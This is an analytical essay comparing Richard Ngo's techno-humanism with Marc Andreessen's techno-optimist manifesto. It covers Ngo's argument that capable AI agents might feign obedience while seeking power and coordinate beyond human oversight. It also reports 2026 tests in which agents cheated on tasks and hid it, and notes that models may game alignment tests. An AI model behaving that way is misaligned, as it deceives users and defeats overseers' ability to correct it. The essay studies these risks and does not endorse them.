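# Richard Ngo's techno-humanism as a reply to Marc Andreessen's techno-optimism

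## Andreessen's manifesto and the accelerationism behind it

Techno-optimism is the view that technology, usually together with free markets, improves human life overall and that people should advance it. On 16 October 2023 the American investor Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which argues that faster technological progress is the answer to nearly every material problem and that slowing artificial intelligence (AI) causes deaths. Later that month Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, replied with *Techno-humanism is techno-optimism for the 21st century*. Ngo shares much of Andreessen's admiration for technology and liberty but disagrees with him about AI. He proposes techno-humanism instead, which combines support for technological progress with a scientific effort to understand human values and keep technology serving them.

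Andreessen helped create Mosaic, one of the first web browsers, in 1993. He then founded the browser company Netscape and later, with Ben Horowitz, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The firm invests in technology companies, so he has a stake in how governments treat the industry, though that alone does not make his arguments wrong. On 1 January 2026 the firm reissued *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), a conversation in which the two founders answer listeners' questions about the manifesto.

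### Weak and strong techno-optimism

People use the word "techno-optimism" loosely, and much of the argument depends on how much a techno-optimist has to believe. In *Techno-Optimism*, the philosopher John Danaher first defines optimism in general as the stance that good does or will prevail over bad. By a stance he means a set of attitudes and beliefs that a person commits to over time. Improvement alone is not enough. If life were miserable, and the future promised the same misery plus an extra ice cream every week, that would not justify optimism. A techno-optimist also believes that technology plays a key role in making the good prevail. Danaher means the products of technology as a whole, since many people who are pessimistic about technology in general still like vaccines.

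Techno-optimism varies in strength, depending on how far the optimist thinks good will outweigh bad, how sure they are of it, and how much they think it depends on technology. In the strongest version, good is certain to prevail by a wide margin, and technology is both necessary and sufficient for that result. In the weakest, good could possibly prevail by a narrow margin, and technology is important but not decisive. Most real positions fall somewhere between. In *Thoughts on techno-optimism* (2023), the economics writer Noah Smith calls himself a techno-optimist with reservations. He thinks that new discoveries have probably become more expensive to find, that technology usually but not always makes life better for most people, and that a good outcome depends heavily on policy.

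Danaher concludes that nobody can defend the strong forms of techno-optimism, because doing so would require knowledge that nobody has. He thinks a modest version, in which the good outcome depends on what people do, may be defensible, but he doubts that any version is credible without institutions that can select and test technologies. His analysis treats technology as tools that people use for their own ends, though he allows that robots and AI may be better thought of as substitutes for human agency.

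### From growth to "a form of murder"

Andreessen wrote the manifesto as a creed. Its paragraphs are a sentence or two long, most begin with "We believe", and it has a list of recommended thinkers instead of notes. It still makes a connected argument, which starts with growth.

Andreessen writes that economic growth has only three sources: more people, more use of natural resources, and better technology. Populations in developed countries are shrinking, and resource use has physical and political limits, so technology is the only source that can last. Since he also holds that "everything good is downstream of growth", he infers that a society that stops advancing its technology will in time lose everything else it values, first through fights over a fixed amount of wealth and eventually through collapse. As evidence that technology can solve serious problems, he notes that agronomists responded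 to starvation with the high-yield crops of the Green Revolution and scientists responded to pandemics with vaccines. He generalises from such cases to the claim that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology caused.

Andreessen believes markets should decide which technologies get built. He follows the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among millions of buyers and sellers, so no central planner can collect it. Prices carry that knowledge. A high price signals an unmet want, entrepreneurs rush to supply it, and the price comes down. Andreessen rejects the complaint that this enriches only the entrepreneurs. He cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture about 2 percent of its economic value. Because the other 98 percent goes to everyone else, Andreessen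 calls innovation in a market philanthropic by a ratio of roughly 50 to 1.

Andreessen uses David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage to answer the fear that machines will leave people without work. Even someone who is best in the world at everything will buy most things from others, because making them would take time away from more valuable work. Andreessen says that in a free market this "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology". This overstates Ricardo's principle, which shows that the less productive party still has something worth trading but does not guarantee that party a minimum income.

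In Andreessen's account, technology and markets together create a loop. Trade and specialisation lower prices, which leaves buyers with money to spend on other things. Entrepreneurs invent products to meet this new demand and employ more people and machines to make them. Andreessen thinks this loop has run for centuries and need never stop, because human wants have no limit. He notes that by 2019 it had produced more jobs, at higher wages, than ever before.

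Andreessen wants intelligence and energy to feed each other in an endless loop. He describes them as ideas and the power to make them real. He thinks everyone should first reach the energy consumption of rich countries, and then use a thousand times as much, with nuclear fission supplying the power now and fusion later. Goods would become as cheap as pencils. This abundance would support a far larger population (he mentions 50 billion people, and more once they settle other planets), and more people would have more ideas.

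On Danaher's scales, this is strong techno-optimism by at least two measures. Andreessen holds that technology is necessary, because no other source of growth lasts, and that it is sufficient to solve material problems. He also expects the good to outweigh the bad by a very wide margin. He is less consistent about whether this outcome is certain. He writes that the spiral "never ends", yet near the close he quotes the physicist David Deutsch as saying that the future is open and people have a duty to fight for a better one. Andreessen says that he is no utopian and that techno-optimism is a material philosophy, not a political one. David Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, rejected both claims, and the manifesto's call for a thousandfold increase in energy and its attacks on socialism support his view.

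Andreessen presents AI as the greatest single addition to intelligence. He calls it a "universal problem solver" and lists causes of death that he thinks it could prevent, including car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire. On this view, if AI arrives later, some people die who would have lived. He goes further and calls it "a form of murder" when people die because an AI that could have saved them was prevented from existing. The charge covers "any deceleration", so it would apply to a delay of a few months for safety tests as well as to a ban.

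A reader can accept that AI will save a great many lives without accepting that delaying it is murder. Murder ordinarily requires an intention to kill, and an official who holds back a product for fear of its dangers is trying to prevent harm. Andreessen also counts the people who die because AI came late, but not those who might die because it came too fast. The total counts against every delay only if fewer people would die from moving too fast, and he does not argue for that in the manifesto. The milder claim, that delay has victims who are easy to overlook, does not depend on this comparison.

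### The case against caution

A section headed "The Enemy" partly explains why he leaves that premise undefended. He writes that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. He believes that a "mass demoralization campaign" has worked against technology and life for six decades, under a dozen names. The first is "existential risk", which refers to threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Others include "sustainability", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management". Andreessen therefore treats the possibility that AI might kill on a large scale as a symptom of demoralisation, and never estimates how likely it is.

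Andreessen opposes the Precautionary Principle, which in its usual form calls for holding back a technology that might do serious harm, even before anyone has proved the harm. He objects that it would have prevented virtually all progress since people first used fire. His main example is nuclear power. He says the principle's inventors meant it to stop the spread of civilian reactors, and he calls this perhaps the most catastrophic mistake Western society has made in his lifetime.

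The nuclear case has some force, because a country that turns down a reactor has to get its energy from somewhere, and the alternatives also do harm. Whether it carries over to AI is another matter. People recover from a reactor accident and build the next one better, whereas those who speak of existential risk fear an accident after which nobody is left to improve anything. Andreessen replies to people in the grip of these ideas mainly with a diagnosis. They suffer from *ressentiment*, a bitterness that gives them mistaken values, and techno-optimists should help them out of it. (He had dealt with fears about AI more directly in June 2023, in an essay called "Why AI Will Save the World".)

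Andreessen briefly addresses the worry that machines might stop serving human purposes. He writes that the "techno-capital machine", his name for the loop of technology and markets, is "not anti-human" and may be the most pro-human thing there is. "All the machines work for us", he adds, and people "will always be the masters of technology". But elsewhere he concedes that one complaint from critics, that technology takes away choice as machines make decisions for people, is "undoubtedly true". He answers that material abundance gives back more freedom than the machines remove. That may well be right about thermostats and navigation software, but it only addresses how much freedom people have on balance and leaves open who is in charge.

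### Nick Land and effective accelerationism

Andreessen takes the term "techno-capital machine" from Nick Land, whom admirers and critics alike regard as an anti-humanist. That is probably why Andreessen denies that the machine is anti-human.

Accelerationists want technological and market change to go faster, for varying reasons. The French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari offered an early version of the idea in *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), where they wondered whether the revolutionary course might be to push the movement of the market further instead of withdrawing from it. Nick Land, a British philosopher, developed the idea in the 1990s at the University of Warwick, where he led a collective called the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit. He describes capitalism as a runaway feedback loop in which commerce and industry stimulate each other. He regards capital as a kind of artificial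 intelligence already at work, and he expects the process to produce machines that surpass human beings and escape their control.

Land welcomes this outcome, which most people who expected it would try to prevent. Ngo quotes with alarm Land's line "Nothing human makes it out of the near future". Land later joined the Dark Enlightenment, a movement that rejects democracy and wants states to be run by chief executives. Not every accelerationist shares these views. Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, on the left, want to use the technology that capitalism has built to move beyond capitalism, so knowing that someone is an accelerationist reveals little about their politics.

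Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a newer and more cheerful related movement. Its earliest known appearance is in a May 2022 newsletter by four pseudonymous writers, including @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord. In December 2023 *Forbes* identified @BasedBeffJezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Many effective altruists want AI companies to be cautious, while supporters of e/acc want the opposite. They hold that life is one way the universe increases its entropy, and that civilisation should therefore spread and use ever more energy. They want to achieve this through artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans at most mental work. They generally think the existential risk from AGI is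 negligible, and say that if it were not, many AGIs competing in a free market would contain the danger better than a government could.

Andreessen's manifesto never uses the words "effective accelerationism". It does declare a belief in "accelerationism", which he defines as the deliberate propulsion of technological development, and its hopes for energy are in line with the movement's. RealClearBooks' *Superhuman Fantasies* (2026) therefore overstates what he wrote when it says he used the document to proclaim himself a de facto spokesman for e/acc, though that is a fair description of his public role, since he had added "e/acc" to his social media profile. The manifesto ends with a list of 56 "patron saints of techno-optimism", whose work he recommends in place of citations. @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord come first only because the list is alphabetical. It also includes Land, Adam Smith,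 Ada Lovelace, Andy Warhol and the fictional John Galt, and the views of those listed conflict too much for anyone to agree with them all.

Besides listing Land's name, Andreessen borrows his idea of a self-reinforcing loop of technology and capital that goes faster the longer it runs, but he reverses the outcome. Land expects the process to discard people, whereas Andreessen expects it to make them richer and more numerous, and he repeats the economist Julian Simon's claim that people are "the ultimate resource". Ngo charges that the manifesto nonetheless inherits something of Land's anti-humanism. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Ngo's essay wondered whether Andreessen was using Land only to explain the economics, without the vision of a world emptied of humans. That seems to be a correct reading of what Andreessen intends, and both optimists and sceptics could accept it.

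Andreessen's stated aims are plainly humanist, but he gives no reason to think Land is wrong about where the loop leads. His evidence that the machine "serves us" is falling prices and rising wages, and Land could accept all of it as a description of the process so far.

### The reaction, and Richard Ngo

Much of the press was hostile. The political scientist Henry Farrell (2023), in *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet*, called the text a credo for a "Religion of Progress" and counted 113 uses of "we believe". Current Affairs' *'Techno-Optimism' is Not Something You Should Believe In* (2023) condemned it as blind faith that justifies the power of elites. Some people who liked technology as much as Andreessen did were also uneasy. Rachyl Jones (2023), in *Silicon Valley rushes to save the case for techno-optimism*, described industry figures distancing techno-optimism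 from the manifesto, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, soon wrote his own reply.

Ngo belongs with this friendlier group of critics, but he came to the subject from AI safety. He had been a research engineer on the AGI safety team at the AI laboratory DeepMind, according to Foresight Institute's *Richard Ngo*, and had created a widely used introductory course on the field. He had also written a report arguing from first principles that AGI is a cause for concern, and he discussed it with Daniel Filan (2022) in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*. When the manifesto appeared, he was working on governance at OpenAI. He published his reply in late October 2023 in his newsletter, *Mind the Future*, and on LessWrong, an online forum where researchers and amateurs debate the risks of AI.

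## Ngo's argument that AI undoes the case for techno-optimism

Ngo begins by agreeing with Andreessen. He writes that techno-optimism was the right view of how to improve the world for almost all of human history, and that people still underrate it. His main example of the harm obstruction does is RTS,S, a malaria vaccine. By his count, it spent 23 years in clinical trials, including six in which the World Health Organization (WHO) took further precautions after other regulators had approved it. The WHO waited because a large trial had recorded more meningitis among vaccinated children. It ran pilot programmes in Ghana, Kenya and Malawi to find out whether the vaccine was responsible, and found no such danger. The caution was defensible given what the WHO knew, but children outside the pilot areas went without a vaccine that would have saved some of them.

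Ngo gives liberty as much credit as technology. Free markets, free speech and open-source projects have repeatedly succeeded, while those who centralise power tend to abuse it or lose it to someone who will. He thinks that even an ideally benevolent government could not compete with billions of people using their tools to improve their own lives and the lives of those around them. His argument about AI depends on crediting this success to humans making their own choices.

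### War, factory farming and fragile defences

Ngo says that three kinds of harm have grown along with technology over the last century, one of which is war. Machine guns and fast-firing artillery made the First World War a slaughter, the Second destroyed whole cities, and the Cold War could have ended civilisation. Ngo attributes our survival to luck and to individuals such as Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who judged a warning of American missiles to be false in 1983, and Vasily Arkhipov, who opposed firing a nuclear torpedo from his submarine in 1962. He argues that a techno-optimist should be able to explain how the world will reliably avoid catastrophe from such weapons, and that nobody can. He wants much stronger mechanisms to stop anyone deploying the next such weapon. A reader on LessWrong asked whether "deploying" meant building or using. The difference is large for nuclear weapons,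 since nine countries have them and nobody has used one in war since 1945.

Exploitation has grown too, because technology lets a few people control many others. Ngo mentions the Atlantic slave trade and the mass deaths under communist and fascist regimes, but he concentrates on factory farming, which readers cannot dismiss as a mistake of the past. He says that factory farms kill about as many animals every year as there have ever been humans, which is roughly right. The Population Reference Bureau estimates that about 117 billion people have ever been born. Farmers slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, mostly chickens, according to United Nations figures. The Sentience Institute has estimated that about three-quarters of farmed land animals live in factory farms, so factory farms kill roughly 60 billion of them a year. Farmed fish probably add around 100 billion, which brings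 the total above the number of humans.

Factory farms supply the cheap meat that buyers want, but the animals, which take no part in the market, suffer for it. So a market can serve everyone who trades in it and still do enormous harm to those who cannot.

The remaining harm is vulnerability to reckless or malicious use of technology. Ngo admires how well supply chains held up during COVID, but he worries about fields in which attackers may overwhelm any defence, above all the engineering of pathogens. He adds that scientists with Chinese and American funding "probably did" engineer a pandemic, a claim that is disputed. Many virologists think the virus passed to people from animals at a market in Wuhan. Several American agencies lean towards a laboratory accident, mostly with low confidence, but an accident would not show that anyone had engineered the virus. Ngo's argument does not depend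 on this claim, because it requires only that a laboratory could now make and release such a pathogen.

Ngo concedes that these harms would not defeat techno-optimism on their own. He says wars have become much rarer as wealth has grown, though they can be far bigger. He expects cheap cultured meat to end factory farming, and thinks humanity might survive its worst weapons, however clumsily, as it has so far. He also thinks remedies that undermined technology and liberty would probably do more harm than the problems they were meant to solve.

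Ngo is too generous to the optimists about war. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which tracks organised violence, counted 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since its records began in 1946. The world was much richer in 2024 than in 2010 but had more armed conflicts. Wars between states are uncommon, though, and the share of people who die in battle is far lower than it was around 1950. The forecast about meat has also met political opposition. Florida and Alabama banned the sale of cultivated meat in 2024, before it was cheap enough to compete, and Andreessen could fairly cite the bans as an example of the obstruction he complains about.

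### AI as a tool

Ngo turns against techno-optimism because of AI. He expects its effects to come in two stages. In the first, people will use AI as a tool that amplifies what they already do. Individuals will invent and build faster, so freedom will bring even greater benefits than before, but weapons designers, dictators and careless laboratories will get the same help. Much will depend on the offense-defense balance, meaning whether a technology helps attackers more than defenders. Ngo says nobody can predict this balance for AI, because that would require foreseeing every use that future inventors will find.

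An optimist who accepts all this might still prefer to build now and sort out the problems later, a strategy Ngo calls fragile. A country that uses AI responsibly can still suffer from countries that don't, and few people work directly on averting the largest dangers.

Andreessen agrees with more of this than his manifesto suggests. In June 2023 his firm, a16z, published his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. In it he rejects the fears that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs or cause crippling inequality, but he accepts that it will help bad people do bad things. He thinks a ban would fail because AI is math and code that anyone can obtain, and only a totalitarian government could stop it spreading. He would rather enforce existing laws, which cover hacking and bioweapons, and use AI itself for defence. For example, he suggests cryptographic signatures so that people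 can tell real videos from fakes.

Andreessen reasons that whatever makes AI dangerous in an attacker's hands makes it powerful in a defender's. But having the same tools does not guarantee that both sides will do equally well. Someone who releases an engineered virus has to succeed only once, while the defenders have to detect it, develop a vaccine and get it to billions of people. In computer security, defenders may have the advantage, since a company can search its own code for flaws before an attacker sees it. Andreessen offers no general reason to expect defence to win, so he does not refute Ngo's claim that nobody knows whether it will.

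The two men also draw opposite lessons from the existence of irresponsible rivals. Andreessen thinks the greatest risk is that China will dominate AI, and concludes that the United States should develop it as fast as possible. Ngo sees the same rivals as a reason to doubt that speed will keep anyone safe. He does not say what a careful country should do if a careless one refuses to slow down, which is a gap in his case.

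### AI as an agent

While AI is only a tool, people still make the choices, and the optimist's reasoning holds. Ngo's most important argument concerns a later stage. As AIs take on longer and more complex tasks, they will have to make more judgements about which outcomes are better. A spelling checker makes hardly any. A system that runs a company's hiring for a year makes them every day. Eventually, Ngo thinks, people will have to regard such systems as agents with values of their own, though perhaps only once AI has gone well beyond human intelligence. His argument can be set out like this:

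1. Technology and liberty have served human values because free people made the decisions, and people tend to push the world towards what they value.
2. AI agents will come to make many of the decisions that people make now.
3. Agents push the world towards their own values, whatever those are.
4. Nobody understands how an AI's values form or how they carry over to new situations, so nobody can take it for granted that they will match human values.
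5. Therefore the good record of technology and liberty does not show that further progress will serve human values.

Ngo still thinks a good outcome is the most likely one. Developers might train AIs to be wise and kind, and such AIs could act as teachers and mentors. They might even look after human moral values better than humans do, since humans are often selfish and short-sighted. But he argues that the past can no longer settle whether the outcome will be good, just as a family firm's fifty years of success are little evidence of how it will do under managers whom nobody has interviewed.

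An optimist could attack the first premise. Andreessen quotes Adam Smith's remark that we get our dinner from the butcher's self-interest, not his benevolence, and says markets do not need people to be well intentioned. If liberty works because competition turns selfish behaviour to everyone's benefit, agents' values may matter much less than Ngo supposes, and selfish AIs could serve people as selfish butchers do. I think this is the hardest objection to answer for the argument as Ngo states it.

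But Smith's butcher serves his customers because he needs their money and cannot take it by force. This mechanism protects people who have something to offer and can refuse a bad deal, and it has never protected the animals he sells as meat. An AI that needed little from humans, or could get what it wanted without their consent, would have no such reason to serve them, so the objection succeeds only if people keep their bargaining power.

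Bad values would also matter less if people could notice and correct them. Ngo accepts that AIs will start with very little power and that people will shut them down when they detect misbehaviour. He uses the principal-agent problem to explain why this may stop working. It is hard to get someone who acts for you to serve your interests when you cannot fully check their work. Suppose a homeowner, the principal, hires a builder, the agent. The homeowner can get a second opinion, withhold payment or sue. These remedies work only if somebody can tell good building from bad, and if the person giving the second opinion is not colluding with the builder.

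Ngo expects highly capable AI to weaken both conditions. AIs will do work that humans cannot oversee, communicate in ways that humans cannot interpret, and coordinate with each other far better than humans can. Hundreds of millions of people will use copies of a single model, so one flaw could affect all of them. An AI whose values conflicted with ours might appear obedient while making choices that increased its own power. Ngo compares the danger to political instability more than to the money a homeowner loses by hiring badly, because a careless principal of superhuman AI could lose control altogether.

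Ngo offers little direct evidence that AIs will develop such values, calling the question too large for the essay and referring readers to other writing. This is enough to support the conclusion above, which rests on ignorance about what AIs will value. Deciding how much progress to give up for safety is harder because it depends on the probability of the bad outcome, and Ngo gives no numerical estimate.

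### Andreessen's denial that AI wants anything

Andreessen had already rejected the idea of AI with its own values in *Why AI Will Save the World*, where he calls the fear that AI will decide to kill people a "category error". He argues that animals have drives because they evolved by competing to survive, whereas AI is code that people build, own and control. In his view, AI has no goals because it is not alive, and it is no more likely to come to life than a toaster.

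"Want" can mean a felt desire, and Andreessen may well be right that AI has none. It can also mean that a system picks actions that lead to some result and tries another route when the first is blocked. A chess program wants to win in this second sense, and an opponent who ignores that will lose. Ngo's argument needs only the second sense. Owning an AI also doesn't guarantee control over it, just as the owner of a business may have very little idea what its managers are doing.

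Elsewhere in the essay, Andreessen treats AI as far more consequential than a toaster. He says it will probably become "the control layer for everything in the world", and that how it is allowed to operate may matter more than anything ever has. He is warning about activists who want to build their own politics into AI. But if the values developers put into AI matter that much, he and Ngo agree about the stakes. They disagree about whether an AI can end up with values that nobody chose.

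In the same passage, Andreessen asks whose values AI should follow, and Ngo gives no good answer in his diagnosis. He writes about "our values" as though people shared them. Liberty is attractive partly because it lets people live together without agreeing, and an AI that served one group perfectly might be a disaster for another.

Andreessen also complains that people who fear AI have no testable hypothesis and cannot say how anyone would know that the danger was near. This was a reasonable challenge in 2023. He is less persuasive when he compares them to an apocalyptic cult and suggests that many worry about AI because they are paid to. He admits that attacking people's motives is not enough, and their motives have no bearing on whether they are right.

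### How much Andreessen owes to Land

Ngo also charges that Andreessen's techno-optimism "draws heavily" on Nick Land. A LessWrong commenter doubted this and thought techno-optimism was already full of humanist values. The commenter pointed to Jason Crawford, a writer on the history of progress, and suggested strengthening the movement's humanist side instead of starting a separate movement.

The manifesto's wording mostly supports the commenter. Andreessen says he believes in accelerationism, but the law he wants to fulfil is Ray Kurzweil's, that technological advances speed up further advances. He also says he believes in humanity, "individually and collectively". Borrowing a phrase from someone and including them on a long reading list does not amount to drawing heavily on their philosophy.

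Ngo's better argument, which does not depend on Land, is that the faster people go, the less time they have to look around them and the more easily they drift away from what they care about. That could happen even to someone with entirely humanist intentions.

### The evidence by late 2026

Three years later, AI agents do long tasks with little supervision, and researchers can test how they behave. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures, among other things, how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA, in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), reported rates of 4.1 percent for Anthropic's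 Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The UK government's AI Security Institute had found similar behaviour in older models when it asked them to find a hidden "flag" in a computer system without breaking certain rules. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, three OpenAI models cheated in 11.4 to 14.1 percent of 475 runs each, and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1 percent. CyberScoop reported that the models did not acknowledge the cheating, and that when a user challenged them, they called the cheating wrong less than half the time.

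These results count against Andreessen's claim that AI has no goals, at least in the sense that matters here. A model that breaks a rule to reach a result is pursuing something other than what its user asked for, and if it does not tell the user, it has created a small principal-agent problem. But the tests do not show that any model has lasting values of its own or seeks power, since an agent that cheats on a task may only be trying to finish it.

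Some of the evidence also fits poorly with Ngo's argument. He expected the risks to grow as AIs became more intelligent, but the British researchers found that more capable models were no more likely to cheat, and suspected that training methods explained the differences instead. The huge spread in Gray Swan's results also suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating. This is somewhat reassuring, but even if models cheat no more often than they do now, their cheating will do more damage once people trust them with more important work.

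Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. When a model does well on a company's alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training made it trustworthy or taught it to game the tests. This supports Ngo's fourth premise, that nobody really understands what values an AI has. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #79* that OpenAI agents communicated and collaborated before a cyberattack in July 2026, which gives some support to Ngo's forecast that AIs would coordinate.

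The AI company Anthropic tried to assess the danger of misaligned AI in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). It argued that its models were very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it had failed to detect. If they did, it thought its safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this reasoning in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They did not think Anthropic had come close to ruling out misalignment. This fits Ngo's account of the principal-agent problem, in which people stay in control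 early on because the agent is still weak.

In November METR turned to the pace of AI research, with far more access to Anthropic's data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Andreessen had asked how anyone would know that they were entering a danger zone. Anthropic had set its threshold in advance, but METR could not say for certain whether the models had crossed it.

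If AI takes over much of the work of AI research, that will confirm Ngo's second premise, and AI will probably advance faster. People would then have less time to find good reasons to trust the models before the models became much more capable. The models' success at research would not show what they value.

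## What techno-humanism proposes and how it weighs speed against risk

Ngo bases techno-humanism on the belief that people understand machines and prices far better than they understand minds, institutions and communities, so he wants a science of human values. He thinks this ignorance underlies bad political decisions, the growing fragility of society, and misaligned AI, whose goals conflict with those of the people it should serve.

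Ngo considered two existing movements before choosing a new name. He says his outlook is common among effective altruists, but they are united by beliefs about what people ought to do and disagree about the future they want. Transhumanists, who want people to use technology to extend their lives and enhance their bodies and minds, have a picture of the future, but Ngo finds it too individualist because it neglects the relationships that give most lives their meaning. His evidence is thin, consisting of two texts by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. One barely mentions other people, and the other discusses relationships only in the last paragraph of a postscript. Neither complaint prevents an effective altruist or a transhumanist from also being a techno-humanist.

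### Harari's term and his objection to it

Ngo took the word "techno-humanism" from *Homo Deus*, a book by the historian Yuval Noah Harari published in English in 2016. In a talk of the same name about the book, Harari (2017) said that earlier revolutions had transformed technology, economies and politics, but humans themselves had hardly changed since the Stone Age. He expected the next revolution to change them. In the passages that the writer Nat Eliason excerpts from the book, techno-humanists accept that *Homo sapiens* will soon cease to matter and want to build a superior model through genetic engineering, nanotechnology and links between brains and computers.

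Ngo says he broadly agrees with this description, but he thinks both the benefits and the dangers of re-engineering brains are a long way off. For the nearer future, he proposes a different kind of upgrade, in which people come to understand their values and how technology can advance them. His techno-humanism therefore differs a good deal from Harari's, because it mostly involves studying people and changing their tools rather than altering the people themselves.

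Harari describes the creed without endorsing it and raises a strong objection. Humanists treat human will as the source of all meaning and authority, so they settle what is good by asking what people want. Techno-humanists would also build tools that change what people want. Once such tools exist, Harari writes, "no matter what our will says, we can always make it say something else". Suppose a man cannot decide whether to leave his job, and a device can suppress either his ambition or his doubts. He cannot choose between them by consulting his wishes, because the device would change those wishes.

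This objection does not literally apply to Ngo's near-term version, because learning what people value does not change their values. But he only postpones the engineering, and knowledge of how values form can also be used to change them. He hopes that AIs will become teachers who help us "become better people", which already implies some change in what people want. A techno-humanist could answer that schools, friends and therapists have always changed people's wishes, and that such changes are acceptable when people understand them, agree to them and can reverse them. That answer is reasonable, but it makes the way people form their wishes as important as the wishes themselves, and Ngo does not say which ways of forming them are legitimate.

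### The research programme

Ngo's programme starts with research into the motives of artificial minds. This should help developers build trustworthy AI, and he expects it to teach people about their own minds too. He also wants the internet to be full of experiments in how people can make decisions together. His examples include prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts; delegative democracy, where voters can lend their votes to someone they trust; and adversarial collaborations, where researchers who disagree design a study together. Experiments that work online could then improve existing institutions.

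In politics, Ngo would draw on the mathematics of voting, bargaining, networks and games, starting with better voting systems. He also wants strict procedures for testing the knowledge that AIs produce. In psychology and several other fields, many published results have failed when researchers repeated the experiments, and AIs could produce doubtful results much faster than people can check them.

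Ngo is hopeful because economics and evolutionary biology each explained a very complicated subject with a few core ideas. He also cites Wikipedia and Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, as institutions that succeeded beyond anyone's expectations. Stack Overflow is a weaker example now that programmers take most of their questions to chatbots. A science of values also faces a difficulty that biology doesn't, because it might establish precisely what two groups want and leave them as opposed as before. Much of the programme therefore depends on whether better procedures can help people who disagree.

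### AI as a mediator

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested one such procedure in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). At Google DeepMind, they built a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

Groups of about five British adults considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person spent five minutes privately writing an opinion. One language model turned these opinions into many possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings using a ranked-choice voting rule that prevented near-identical statements from splitting the vote. Participants then ranked the leading statements themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner.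 The system used the criticisms to draft new statements, and the group voted again. Each question took about 15 minutes.

To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups and chose one member of each at random to act as mediator. They trained these mediators and offered them a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement 56 percent of the time and the human's 44 percent. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly, even after the researchers adjusted for their greater length. The margin was modest, and the human mediators were amateurs who had no chance to revise their work after criticism. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view.

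The second round of voting gives better evidence that the procedure itself helps. In three further sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the original between 64 and 68 percent of the time. To test whether they just liked what they had put more effort into, the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote criticisms but the machine received them in only some cases. Groups ranked the statements higher when it had received them.

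People's opinions also moved closer together after mediation by the machine, but not after they simply read each other's views. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of an issue, so a group split 80 to 20 scored 60 points and an evenly divided group scored zero. They had recruited most of their 5,734 participants online without trying to match the population, but they found similar effects in a virtual citizens' assembly that did match it. The assembly had 200 members, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*.

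Harari's objection applies to this kind of shift in opinion, because a mediator that quietly steered people's views would be redesigning their wills for them. Tessler and colleagues looked for bias in the machine's statements and concluded that it did not explain the shifts. But their system was designed only to write statements the group would endorse, and the same method would work for someone who wanted groups to endorse a particular policy.

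Later work has concentrated on fairness and scale. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) starts from a trilemma described by the political scientist James Fishkin. It is hard to combine an equal voice for everyone, large numbers of participants and careful thought. A referendum achieves the first two, and a citizens' assembly achieves the first and third. Tessler and colleagues think AI mediation might ease the conflict but has not solved it. They report that the machine's first statements gave minorities weight in proportion to their numbers, while its revised statements gave them more.

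A tendency seen in one set of experiments may not hold for the next minority. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) therefore proposes a rule called the proportional veto core, which gives each bloc veto power in proportion to its size. If 30 percent of a group all prefer more than 70 percent of the possible statements to the one proposed, that statement fails. Since the possible statements are practically endless, the paper also develops algorithms that can satisfy the rule without examining them all.

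Some objections would remain even if the vote were fairer. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's 2025 argument that Habermas never wanted discussion steered towards consensus, and that optimising for agreement may undermine the free exchange that makes agreement worth having. People may also stay away from deliberation run by AI. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites a study in which people were less willing to take part if AI ran the deliberation, especially if they already distrusted AI, although the study did not show them what such a system could produce.

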